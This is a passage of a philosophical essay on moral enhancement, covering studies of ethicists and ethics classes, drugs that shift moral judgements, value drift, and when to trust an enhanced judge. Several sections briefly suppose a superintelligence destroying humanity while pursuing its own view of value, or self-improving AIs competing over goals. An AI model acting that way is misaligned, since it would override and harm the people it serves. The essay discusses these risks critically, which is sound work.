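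Ethicists were more likely to report eating no mammal meat (27%, compared with 20% and 13% in the other groups). They also thought professors should give a larger share of their income to charity than the other groups recommended. But the ethicists who gave anything reported giving 3.7% of their income on average, almost the same as professors outside philosophy.

Schwitzgebel and Rust tested professors' behavior as well as their self-reports by sending them up to three emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists who got all three answered 1.9 of them on average, and the other two groups answered 1.8 and 1.9. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and certainly received all three, only 31% answered them all. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude from this and other studies that, on average, ethicists behave no differently from other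 professors. Researchers who repeated the survey in German-speaking countries found much the same, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat.

Behaviour is a poor measure of moral knowledge. If eating meat is wrong, perhaps studying philosophy helped ethicists discover this without making them care enough to stop. Schwitzgebel and Rust also consider whether philosophical reflection mostly helps people justify what they were going to do anyway. The results on meat don't fit this well, because many ethicists condemned something they went on doing. But philosophers might have picked up their opinions about meat from colleagues, in which case their greater disapproval isn't evidence of greater insight.

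### Teaching students about meat

An experiment can avoid the bias that arises because students choose whether to study ethics. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) split 1,332 students from four philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing for vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a video that included footage of factory farms. The other group did the same for charity, using an article by Singer. Assignment was close to random in some classes and more haphazard in others. Singer and Cokelet expected the class on meat to reduce students' meat purchases. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because philosophy professors condemned eating meat much more often than other professors but reported eating it about as often.

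Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat said that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff that excluded most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. A second test, using free meal vouchers, found no difference, though students redeemed only a third of the vouchers.

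*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports similar results with 730 students. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%. Half of the students saw a film with factory-farm footage, which made no detectable difference to their opinions. So the opinions probably didn't depend on shocking images.

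It is less clear that the students changed their minds because the argument was good. In the first study, vegetarian teaching assistants led all the discussions about meat. Every group had read the same article, but the share who agreed with its conclusion ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the assistant. Students may have responded to the argument, to their feelings about animals, or to a likeable vegetarian. Singer's argument about charity seems to have been less persuasive. Students who studied it were slightly *less* inclined than the others to avoid spending a lot on luxuries, perhaps because they resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

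The researchers chose meat as the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat. If those philosophers are right, the class improved students' moral judgement. But the class was close to what Schaefer calls direct enhancement, because the teachers had a good idea beforehand of which way a successful lesson would move students. The assistants did present arguments on both sides, so students had some chance to notice if the philosophers were wrong.

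### Changing the answer with a pill

A drug can change people's moral judgements even when they have heard no argument. Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that boosts the effects of serotonin, and compared it with a placebo and another drug. On citalopram, people were more likely to say that killing one person to save several was wrong, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as when someone must be pushed to their death. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game where the person who made a rejected offer loses money.

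Terbeck and colleagues (2013) gave people propranolol, a heart drug that dampens physical arousal, and found that it also made them more likely to condemn harmful acts done in person and at close range. This was surprising because, if emotional arousal makes people recoil from pushing the man, a drug that reduces arousal should have made them more willing to push him.

Consequentialists will usually think that both drugs made people's judgements worse, while many deontologists will think they made them better, and there is again no agreed set of correct answers to settle the disagreement. The drugs changed people's judgements without giving them new facts about the trolley cases or revealing mistakes in their reasoning.

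Even if we knew which moral judgements were correct, a drug that shifted all of someone's judgements in the same direction would improve them only in some situations. Suppose a drug makes someone 10 percentage points more likely to condemn a sacrifice, whether or not it is wrong. If 70% of the sacrifices they consider are wrong, their overall accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, because it rises by 10 points on those cases and falls by 10 on the other 30%. If only 30% are wrong, their overall accuracy falls by 4 points. The same drug could therefore improve the judgement of a ruthless general's adviser and worsen that of a doctor who has to decide which patients to treat first.

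Magnetic stimulation of the brain can change moral judgements too. Young and colleagues (2010) used it to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a region behind the ear that helps people work out what others are thinking. People then judged someone less severely for a failed attempt to cause harm, such as putting sugar in a friend's coffee in the belief that it is poison. Most of us would call this change a deterioration, but in doing so we rely on our own moral view that what the would-be poisoner believed matters a great deal.

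*Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), a chapter in a handbook of neuroethics, warns that most experiments of this kind are too contrived to show what would happen in real life. It cites more realistic evidence from medicine, where doctors have used drugs such as lithium and methylphenidate to reduce aggression in violent offenders with ADHD and in children with conduct disorder. These results don't show that cognitive enhancement improves moral judgement, even though some healthy students take methylphenidate, a stimulant, to help them study. The patients had psychiatric conditions, and they could have become less aggressive without judging moral questions any better. There is little research on whether stimulants or modafinil, a drug for staying awake, change healthy people's moral judgements.

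### Whisky and the right reasons

Sparrow thinks it is a mistake to call such changes moral improvements. In *Better living through chemistry*, he points out that a sedative gas can stop an assault without making the attacker a better person. Changing someone's feelings isn't enough either. Whisky may give you the courage to do the right thing, and ecstasy may fill you with compassion, but few people would say that either drug had made you more moral. The same courage might help you rob a bank, and compassion for whoever is nearby can make it harder to follow an abstract principle or help people far away when morality requires it.

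For Sparrow, acting morally means acting for the right reasons, which requires being sensitive to whether those reasons are present. If you help someone because they are in need, you wouldn't have been moved in the same way if they had been fine. A drug that enhanced morality in this sense would have to make people "feel love only for what is worthy of love". Citalopram doesn't appear to be that selective. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments didn't do very well by this standard either, since the order of two stories influenced their judgements without being a reason to think differently about them.

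Sparrow also contrasts drugs with education. A teacher treats the student as someone who can respond, and must be able to justify the lesson if the student asks. Someone who changes another person's motives with a drug treats them as an object, even if the effect on the brain is the same. Sparrow is mainly concerned with freedom, but the difference also matters for knowledge, because a drug such as citalopram gives people no argument to examine. A student who objects to Rachels's argument may find a real flaw in it, and then the teacher learns something too.

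He also worries that if scientists claimed they could measure who was more moral, some people would argue that the morally enhanced should have more votes. Dictators would claim that the science showed they were superior, and it would be difficult to prove them wrong because people disagree so much about what being moral involves.

### Knowing when to feel empathy

Defenders of moral enhancement can accept much of this. According to the chapter *Moral Neuroenhancement*, a brain intervention counts as a moral enhancement only if it makes someone a better moral agent, or if people can reasonably expect it to. Strengthening one capacity may not do that. Sharper hearing would make someone trapped in a noisy place miserable, and a stronger memory could make life worse for a soldier haunted by war.

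Empathy has similar drawbacks. Counsellors who can't distance themselves from their clients' pain may become too exhausted to help them. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will flood the post office with coins for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but will hardly notice a report that more people will die because hospitals are underfunded. So the chapter proposes developing a higher-level ability to recognise when empathy is appropriate and to feel or suppress it accordingly. The same would apply to anger, disgust and the sense of fairness. People might develop this control through drugs, brain stimulation or ordinary moral teaching.

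This is a good answer to the example of whisky, which makes people braver whether or not bravery is appropriate. According to the chapter, drugs may not be so different from education, since parents instil many values in their children long before they explain them. Parents do this, but children can ask for the explanation when they grow up.

But knowing when empathy is appropriate is already a large part of moral knowledge. Narveson and Huemer would disagree about whether we should feel for the ten people in B who would never exist in A, even if each had perfect control over his feelings. Gibbard's Caligula might also have excellent control, using empathy to choose his tortures and switching it off while he carries them out. None of the drugs in these experiments is known to give people the ability the chapter describes, and it is hard to see how a drug could do that without also improving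 their understanding of moral reasons.

Sparrow allows in a footnote that a drug might help people respond to reasons they could already understand, by improving their ability to follow a moral argument or by calming the rage that stops them listening to one. Researchers could test for a small part of this. If a drug made people's verdicts on the push and the switch depend less on which case they saw first, it would reduce a known error, and researchers could establish this without deciding which verdict was right. But a drug that made people condemn everything would also reduce this error.

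## Does a failed attempt leave later attempts better placed?

No drug or course researchers have tested so far has clearly made people better at answering disputed moral questions. A failed enhancement may also be harder to recognise than an aeroplane crash, because it may alter the judgment of the people who have to decide whether it worked. This is a problem for optimists who expect later attempts to go better, as later aeroplanes did.

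### The argument from repeated attempts

The optimists' argument draws on ideas from Walker, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who became known for warning about AI but began as an enthusiast for superhuman minds. It goes roughly like this:

1. An attempt at enhancement that yields no moral insight may still yield ability or information.
2. Ability and information help people judge that attempt and design the next one.
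3. So a failed attempt leaves people better placed than they would have been without it.
4. So people who keep trying will succeed more often than the odds of a single attempt suggest.

Repetition helps even if people learn nothing from their failures. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed.

Yudkowsky (1999) argues in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that enhancement might build on itself. Intelligence produces technology, so people made more intelligent by technology should be better at inventing the next enhancement. He thought the first enhanced humans or artificial minds might create their successors within months or days. Walker similarly imagines larger-brained philosophers who might design a second generation with brains of 4,000 cubic centimetres. The first generation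 could do this even if it had failed to answer any moral questions.

Walker also suggests gaining information cheaply, starting with experiments that give rats brains twice the normal size. He doesn't expect any one experiment to be decisive. One team might double the size of the neocortex while another enlarged the whole brain by half, and one team's failure wouldn't test the other's idea. He cites geneticists who tried to cure inherited dwarfism in mice with a rat growth-hormone gene. Some of the mice grew to one and a half times the normal size, which showed that the gene worked but that the researchers couldn't yet control it.

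Some results of animal experiments are easy to see, such as a mouse growing too big. A rat with a larger brain might get through mazes faster, but we couldn't tell from this whether a larger brain would improve anyone's moral judgement. People could therefore learn a lot from animal experiments about raising ability, but very little about producing moral insight.

Bostrom thinks people may not know which parts of themselves they would give up until they understand the alternatives better, so he recommends "careful, incremental exploration". They could also learn from each other's experiences and from works of imagination. He accepts that there will be disasters and setbacks, but says people must do whatever it takes to avoid one that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

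Gains in ability may run out before they produce any insight. An essay in MIT Technology Review points out that a process that feeds on its own results can settle at a fixed point instead of growing forever. Suppose the first enhancement adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never exceed 20 points, so a moral question that requires a gain of 25 will stay out of reach. The bigger concern in the essay is motivation, which is hard to pass on. Clever beings might invent entertainment so absorbing that they lose interest in further enhancement.

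A failed attempt is also evidence that enhancement can't answer the question. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that enhancement can answer some moral question, and that if it can, each attempt has a 30% chance of doing so. If it can't, that is perhaps because the error theorists are right. The first attempt then has a 15% chance of success. After five failures, you should put the chance that enhancement can answer the question at only 14%. Even if people had learned so much from the failures that the sixth attempt was certain to work if enhancement can answer the question, its chance of success would be 14%, slightly lower than the first attempt's. Failed attempts can therefore leave people better placed than if they had never tried, but with less reason for hope than when they began.

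### Three kinds of failure

Some attempts will change nothing, as when a drug meant to improve working memory has no effect. People will have lost some time and money, and they will know that the drug doesn't work.

Other attempts will raise ability without producing moral insight. More working memory might not end Maya and Tom's disagreement about A and B, but it would make them better at designing the next enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a 2025 essay in favour of amplifying human intelligence, the blogger tsvibt gives a reason to expect ability to lead to insight eventually. Responding to people who say that humanity needs wisdom, not cleverness, tsvibt argues that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks too, and that even values depend on understanding.

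The most dangerous failures damage the standard by which people judge the results. Suppose an implant dulls Maya's and Tom's concern for the well off, and both come to prefer B as a result. They may regard this as a discovery and recommend the implant to everyone. When they design the next enhancement, they will try to strengthen the same tendency. The argument's second premise then fails, because their extra ability helps them move faster in the wrong direction.

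### Yudkowsky's early wager

As a teenager, Yudkowsky argued for creating superhuman minds, and his argument didn't allow for this kind of damage. In a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) observed that most goals serve other goals. You cross the room to get a tissue, which you want so you can blow your nose and stop an itch. Such chains usually end in a goal that evolution gave us without any justification. The meaning of life, he thought, would be a goal that justified itself. He couldn't work out what it was, so he adopted an "Interim Meaning", to find the real one by creating minds far greater than ours.

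Yudkowsky (1998) set out the argument in steps:

1. Start with no values at all.
2. Either every goal has zero value or at least one has some value. If every goal has zero value, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility can't favour one choice over another. You can therefore act as if something has value.
3. You don't know what has value, but a superintelligence could probably find out, and it would then do what is right.
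4. So creating a superintelligence has positive value.

The second step is arithmetically sound. If the chance that anything matters is *p*, and an option would be worth *V* if something did and nothing otherwise, then its expected value is *pV*. Since *p* multiplies the value of every option, it doesn't affect which one is best. But Yudkowsky also assumed that moral questions have unique answers that don't depend on anyone's opinions. If Street is right that value depends on what creatures care about, a superintelligence could search forever for values that don't depend on this caring, and might meanwhile destroy the creatures whose caring made anything valuable.

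In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls how he used to answer people who feared that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He said they must think either that wiping out humanity was right, in which case it should happen, or that nothing was right, in which case they had no reason to object. He overlooked the possibility that it would be wrong and the superintelligence would do it anyway, because he assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would do it. Gibbard's Caligula gives us reason to doubt that assumption.

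The argument still has defenders. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Real meaning of life has been found*, endorses the version in Yudkowsky's 1999 essay, in which a mind with no goals reasons its way to a goal. A commenter asks why such a mind would bother to reason, or care about the result.

Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. In January 2002, he told a correspondent that the essay was "a bit obsolete". In another message that month, he wrote that nobody could answer what the meaning of life is without first understanding how evolution had produced creatures who ask. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a powerful AI should instead aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, as far as their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky later presented the economist Bryan Caplan with a list of claims about AI, including that AIs "are not automatically nice".

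By 2008 he thought his worst mistake had been to believe that calling something his best guess excused him for acting on it. He wrote that people can use vague ideas while they look for better ones, but "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding". He compared himself to the alchemists, who couldn't have known why turning lead into gold was so hard and poisoned themselves trying.

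The alchemists' failures helped later chemists only because other people survived to read their notes. Tsvibt distinguishes problems that people can solve by trial and error from "one-shot" problems, which have to be solved by thinking because a failure leaves nobody able to try again. Governments are an intermediate case, since a country has only one at a time and can't try out many in a century.

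Yudkowsky gave up the idea of risking everything on one mind whose motives nobody understood, but he still hopes for better minds. According to tsvibt, he now sees raising human intelligence as a leading way to escape the danger from AI, mainly because very intelligent people might work out how to make AI safe.

### The odds of success before damage

A simple model shows how much the danger of damage matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and damages people's standard of judgement with probability *c*. Otherwise, people can try again with the same odds. They succeed on the first attempt with probability *s*, on the second with probability (1 − *s* − *c*)*s*, and so on. Adding these up gives:

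chance of success before damage = *s* / (*s* + *c*)

If *s* is 0.3, the chance is 75% when *c* is 0.1 and 97% when *c* is 0.01, both much better than the 30% chance of a single attempt. But a chain like Walker's requires several successes in a row, because each generation has to build on the last. If it takes five, the chance of completing the chain is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, when *c* is 0.1, and about 85% when *c* is 0.01.

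The chance of eventually succeeding depends only on the ratio of *s* to *c*. If people become so timid that both probabilities halve, they will take longer but have the same chance.

Bostrom's incremental approach has a similar problem. Suppose people replace five large steps with ten steps of half the size, and each attempt at a step still succeeds 30% of the time. If halving the step size cuts *c* from 0.1 to 0.05, the chance of completing all ten steps is 21%, slightly lower than with the five large steps. If it cuts *c* to 0.025, the chance is 45%. Taking smaller steps improves the overall chance of success only if *c* falls by a larger proportion than the step size.

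### Learning, undoing and unenhanced controls

The model leaves out learning, which makes it too pessimistic. Suppose each attempt that does no damage teaches people enough to halve the risk of damage in the next one. The risk then falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of avoiding damage altogether is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which never falls below 81%. People would have about an 81% chance of completing the five steps, compared with 24% without learning. Most of the remaining risk comes from the first few attempts, when people know least, which is a good reason to begin with enhancements that couldn't do much damage even if they failed badly.

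People might also be able to undo the damage from a failed enhancement. The effects of a drug that wears off in a day are easier to reverse than those of a heritable genetic change. But people whose moral standards have been damaged may like the result and not want to reverse it. So it would help to have unenhanced controls who still judge by the old standard. If a few hundred volunteers try an implant while everyone else waits, a mistake need not affect the judgement of the whole species.

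If the controls detect 90% of damage and can reverse 90% of what they detect, they will undo 81% of damage, which reduces *c* from 0.1 to 0.019. But they may also reverse some real improvements, because a wiser person's views can look strange to everyone else.

| Case | *s* | *c* | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.30 | 0.100 | 75% | 24% |
| Controls undo 81% of damage | 0.30 | 0.019 | 94% | 74% |
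| They also undo a third of successes | 0.20 | 0.019 | 91% | 64% |

Even quite narrow-minded controls improve the odds of eventual success, as long as they reverse a larger share of the damage than of the improvements. But they can only protect people from new distortions. Street argues that if moral realism is true, evolution has already distorted everyone's moral judgement. If it has, the controls will share the distortion and may reverse any enhancement that removes it.

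### Value drift

Value drift is a change in an agent's values that its earlier self would not endorse. If each generation of enhanced people keeps 95% of the previous generation's values, parents and children will seem to agree about nearly everything, but only about 36% of the original values will remain after 20 generations. Proceeding in small steps could even hide the change, because each generation would compare itself with its parents and not with us.

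Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect less drift than this. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want to kill people and knows the pill would lead him to do it. Minds that can modify themselves precisely should therefore tend to keep their original motives.

Gandhi knows what the pill does, but someone who takes a memory enhancer may have no idea how it will affect their values ten years later. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems would face this problem too, and that most of those able to improve themselves would therefore have good reason not to. Even copying a goal exactly may not help. If an AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips it makes itself gives the same goal to a more capable successor, the successor will want to maximise its own output, and the two will compete for steel. Two mothers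 who each want the best for their own children likewise have the same goal in one sense, but they may compete for the last place at a good school.

Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill would also protect bad values. If someone offered a slave owner a pill that would make him see slavery as monstrous, he could refuse because he didn't want to free his slaves. People who rejected every change their present values condemned might become much better reasoners without correcting their worst moral mistakes.

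Drift in our values isn't always a loss. If Bostrom is right that some of our values may lie in ways of living we can't yet appreciate, a change could be acceptable if we oppose it only out of ignorance, but not if we would still oppose it after understanding it fully.

This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because the people who are fully acquainted with the new way of life are usually the ones it has changed. Temporary enhancements would help a little. Someone could spend a week with much stronger sympathy for strangers, return to normal, and then decide whether they had seen something important or had just been in an unusual mood. But they would still have to rely on their ordinary judgment to interpret the memory.

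### Flawed people designing moral improvements

The people who design moral enhancements will have moral flaws too. Andersson uses this point against Persson and Savulescu in a 2014 blog post, *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*. If people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu say, the institutions that design and run a moral enhancement programme will also be deficient. Enhancing people before writing the rules wouldn't help, since somebody would still have to supervise the enhancing. And if people are already good enough to run the programme well, they don't need it.

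Schaefer replied in the comments that the same argument would count against moral education, because parents and teachers have flaws too. He also thought Andersson had confused being fallible with being usually wrong. People may make good moral decisions most of the time and occasionally fail catastrophically, in which case they could use their usual good judgement to design something that makes the catastrophes rarer.

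Engineers have solved a similar problem with metal plates. They can make a very flat plate without a flat one to copy by repeatedly comparing three uneven plates and scraping away the high spots. Two plates aren't enough, because a slightly domed plate can fit perfectly against a slightly hollow one. Comparing each with a third plate exposes the error. Flawed moral judges might correct one another in a similar way if they had different flaws, but judges with matching flaws could agree completely and all be wrong.

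Andersson suspects that the flaws do match. He replied to Schaefer that racism and global poverty don't look like occasional lapses by people who are normally good. A racist usually acts on his moral judgements, which are themselves racist. Andersson also considers education less risky than biological enhancement, because people can stop listening to a lecture and moral debate develops over time, while an enhancement arrives as a finished product.

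Schaefer proposes starting with weak enhancements that change people's inclinations by only a few percentage points, about as much as traditional moral education does, and preferring indirect methods. This seems right and fits the model, in which designers don't have to be good people as long as they produce improvements more often than damage and someone can undo many of their mistakes.

But designers may not be aiming at moral improvement. Another commenter pointed out that a company might pay for enhancements that made its staff loyal, and a government might want citizens to hold the ideology it favors. Each could call the result moral, and inhumane movements could use the same methods. Bostrom cites the eugenics movement and Soviet totalitarianism as warnings against central plans to create better people, and wants individuals to choose their own enhancements. Their choices would also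 be many experiments at once, with the people who refused as controls.

### Should permanent choices wait?

Repeated attempts take time. When *s* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.01, five successes take about 16 attempts on average. If each attempt takes 20 years, because enhanced children have to grow up before anyone can judge the result, they will take more than three centuries in total. Bostrom points out that 150,000 people die every day without access to enhancement, or about 55 million a year, and sees this as a reason to move as quickly as possible, other things being equal. People also have to make moral choices in the meantime, including some that can't be reversed.

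Suppose a government has to choose once and for all between two policies. It has 60% credence in a moral theory that favours one policy and 40% in a theory that favours the other. Acting on the true theory is worth 100 and acting on the false one is worth nothing. If the government acts now on the theory it thinks more likely, its choice is worth 60 on average.

The government could instead wait for an enhanced judge who is right 90% of the time. Following the judge would be worth 90 on average, but a disaster might destroy everything at stake first. If the risk of this is *r*, waiting is better only when 90(1 − *r*) is more than 60, the value of acting now, so *r* must be below one third. If the judge is right only 70% of the time, *r* must be below one seventh. A judge who was right less than 60% of the time would be useless, because the government would do better to follow its own opinion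 whatever the judge said.

If the risk of disaster is 1% a year, it is worth the government waiting up to about 40 years for the better judge and 15 years for the worse one. If the risk is 0.1% a year, those limits rise to about 400 and 150 years. So waiting 300 years for Walker's chain would be worthwhile only at the lower risk and for the better judge.

The government also can't be sure that the chain will produce a good judge. Suppose damage anywhere in the chain leaves a judge who is no better than a coin toss, and nobody notices. If the chain has an 85% chance of success, waiting is worth about 84 on average, so it is better than acting now only if the risk of disaster is below about 29%. If the chain has only a 24% chance of success, waiting is worth slightly less than the 60 from acting now, so the government should act now even if waiting is perfectly safe.

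These calculations apply only to choices people can't reverse. A government that is unsure how much animals matter can tax meat now and repeal the tax later, so it has little reason to wait for a better judge. But it can't bring back a species it has allowed to die out. It therefore makes sense to act provisionally on the most plausible moral view while trying to keep other options open, although keeping them open can be expensive.

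Radical enhancement may itself be a permanent choice. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), Nicholas Agar argues against raising human abilities beyond their normal range. He thinks people would lose the goods that come from using their current abilities, such as understanding a mathematical problem they have solved themselves, and that tools can provide most of the practical benefits. For example, a pharaoh who wants a pyramid would do better to build machines to move the stone than to give his workers drugs and robotic limbs. But leaving people as they are may not be safe, if Persson and Savulescu are right that human moral weakness could lead to catastrophe.

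The calculations also assume that the two theories' stakes can be compared. I assigned a value of 100 to acting on either theory when it is true, but one theory might treat the choice as far more important than the other does. Suppose acting on the less likely theory is worth 1,000 if that theory is true. If the government acts now, it should then favour that theory, which has an expected value of 400 (40% of 1,000). Waiting for the judge who is right 90% of the time is worth 414 before accounting for the risk of disaster, so the government should wait only if that risk is below about 3%.

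It is often unclear what would make such a comparison correct. The total view measures a choice by the welfare it produces, while a theory that forbids killing the innocent may provide no quantity to compare with that. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that when people can compare theories in this way, they should choose the option with the highest expected value, in a broad moral sense. When theories provide quantities but no common scale, they propose adjusting the scales to give the theories equal influence, then weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. If the government did this, it would count both theories' stakes as equal and could again accept a risk of up to one third.

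## When should enhanced moral judgement be trusted?

A government that waits for an enhanced judge will still have to decide whether to believe it. Ordinary people would have to estimate how often the judge is right, which is harder than assuming a figure such as 90%, because they could not fully follow its thinking. The easiest case to start with is their own judgement after an enhancement, since they know themselves well.

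### Trusting your future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which links what you believe now to what you expect to believe later. If you learned today that you would be 70% confident tomorrow that eating meat is wrong, Reflection would require you to be 70% confident of it now. If P₀ is your confidence today and P₁ is your confidence tomorrow, the principle is:

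P₀(claim | P₁(claim) = *r*) = *r*

The vertical bar means "given that". If you don't know how confident you will be tomorrow, your confidence today should be the average of the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who is equally likely to end up 90% or 30% confident should be 60% confident today. This is often good advice, since you will usually know everything tomorrow that you know today and a bit more. It would also make enhancement very easy to trust, because you should already believe anything you expected an enhancement to make you believe.

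*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes a counterexample to Reflection that David Christensen published in 1991. An imaginary drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you will take it tonight, Reflection requires you to have that same confidence now. That is clearly wrong, because the drug's effect on your opinion has nothing to do with whether you can fly.

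Van Fraassen supported Reflection with an argument about betting. Suppose you are 1% confident today that you can fly, and will be 99% confident tomorrow. Today you would think it fair to sell a bookmaker a one-cent ticket that pays a dollar if you can fly. Tomorrow you would think it fair to buy the ticket back for 99 cents. You lose 98 cents whether or not you can fly. Briggs replies that being open to such a loss doesn't always mean your beliefs are incoherent. Here it means only that you doubt your future self, with good reason.

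In a reply to critics, van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would derange him. Spohn (2023) writes that it is now well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, restricts when we should defer by separating trust in a weather forecaster's information from trust in her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. Suppose you trust her judgement, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of rain, you should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. The same applies to your future self. In a year you may have forgotten that you ate sushi this morning, but that is no reason to doubt it now. So on Elga's repaired principle, you defer completely only to a future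 self whose judgement you trust, and you allow for anything that self will have forgotten.

More precisely, Briggs says you should obey Reflection if you are certain that all your new evidence will be true and that you will respond to it by conditionalising. This means giving a claim the confidence you previously thought it would deserve if you got that evidence. Few people can be certain that they will always do this, so Briggs adds a rule for partial trust. You take your predicted future confidence and subtract the amount by which you expect it to exceed what your evidence will support.

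For example, a magician called Persi is about to tell you how a coin landed. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing, but he is so eloquent that you will be certain he is right either way. If you learn that you will soon be certain of heads, you should be 95% confident of heads now, since Persi is always right when he knows and right half the time when he guesses. Similarly, an enhanced judge might be so eloquent that you become more confident in their judgements than their knowledge justifies.

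### Which changes count as improvements?

You can use these rules only if you already have a view about what good reasoning is. Briggs imagines a William James University where all the professors think that people can choose what to believe. In the example, you are undecided about God and expect that studying there would make you 90% confident that God exists. If you think the university would ruin your standards of evidence, this prediction shouldn't affect your present opinion. If you think it would teach you to notice evidence you have been missing, you should already be 90% confident. If you think it would do a bit of both, your confidence should be somewhere in between.

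Moral enhancement raises the same difficulty. Suppose you are 40% confident that eating meat is wrong, and you learn that an implant would make you 90% confident. If the implant would help you notice evidence and respond to it properly, you should move to 90% now. If it would raise your confidence regardless of the evidence, you should stay at 40%. If you think these are equally likely, Briggs's rule gives 65%. But you have to supply the odds yourself, which requires a view about whether, say, stronger sympathy for animals helps people see moral reasons or distorts their judgement. This is partly a moral question, and may be close to the one you hoped the implant would help you answer.

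Some enhancements don't fit the rule. Briggs assumes that you can list in advance everything you might learn, which you couldn't do if the enhancement gave you a new concept. Standard probability theory also assumes that people are already certain of every logical truth, whereas a cognitive enhancement might help mainly by showing people what follows from their existing beliefs. Elga avoids this second problem in arithmetic by treating the answer to a sum as if it were an ordinary unknown fact. Someone could treat the conclusion of a moral argument the same way, but would still need to say which new thoughts count as discoveries.

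Elga adds that people have more reason to trust a past or future self who shares most of their background opinions, as is usually the case when someone changes gradually. After a religious revelation, or a philosophical idea that reorganises someone's thinking, the earlier and later selves may inevitably distrust each other. So you could probably trust yourself after taking a mild memory aid, but it would be much harder to know whether to trust the judgement you would have with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres.

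### Deferring to a better mind

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a future superintelligence would be better placed than we are to know things, so its beliefs on most topics would probably be more likely to be true than ours. He concludes that we should defer to its opinion "whenever feasible", and calls this the principle of epistemic deference. Epistemic deference means adopting another's belief because they are more likely to be right, without understanding their reasons.

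The qualifications "probably" and "on most topics" leave room for exceptions, and morality could be one, since Bostrom also thinks that a superb planner might be unable to grasp moral facts. Deference is feasible only if people can find out what the superintelligence believes, and an indifferent one might not tell them. The principle also doesn't help people recognise a superior moral judge, because it applies only to minds whose beliefs are already more likely to be true.

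*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) contrasts two views of what to do with your own opinion when a reliable authority gives a verdict. Preemptionists, such as Linda Zagzebski, think the verdict should replace your own reasons. On a total evidence view, you should add the verdict to your own reasons and weigh them all together.

The main argument for letting a judge's verdict replace your own reasons is that giving weight to your own opinion would make you less accurate. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, you are right about 60%, and your errors are independent of the judge's. You will disagree on 41% of the questions, and the judge will be right in about 93% of those disagreements. Always following the judge will make you right 95% of the time, but sticking to your own view in a random half of the disagreements will lower that to 77.5%.

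But nobody who weighed the evidence sensibly would choose at random. They would follow the judge in nearly every disagreement, and keep their own view only when they had an unusually strong reason for it that the judge might have missed. Lange favours this approach. On Lange's account, people should defer to a reliable authority by default, but should hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have tested the authority.
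- There is evidence that the authority is biased or keeps making errors.
- An equally reliable authority disagrees.
- They have independent reasons that the authority has plausibly not considered.

Lange's conditions are meant for AI systems, such as those that read medical scans, but they would suit an enhanced person too. The first condition is the hardest to meet in ethics, because disputed moral questions have no agreed answers to check against.

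### When the verdict is a surprise

Suppose you are 95% confident that parents may spend more on their own children than on strangers' children who need the money more. You are also 80% confident that an enhancement has improved Maya's moral judgement. If it has, she is right 95% of the time. If it hasn't, it has corrupted her judgement and she answers at random. You ask her about your claim, and she denies it.

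| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Chance that Maya denies the claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, enhancement worked | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.038 |
| Claim false, enhancement worked | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.038 |
| Claim true, Maya corrupted | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Claim false, Maya corrupted | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.176 |

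Bayes's theorem then gives your new confidence in each:

claim: (0.038 + 0.095) / 0.176 ≈ 76%

enhancement: (0.038 + 0.038) / 0.176 ≈ 43%

Her answer lowers your confidence in the enhancement because a sound judge would deny a claim like this only 9.5% of the time, while a corrupted one would deny it half the time. Elga makes the same point with a forecaster who is confident that it will rain eggplants tomorrow. You would conclude that the forecaster was crazy, however good her record.

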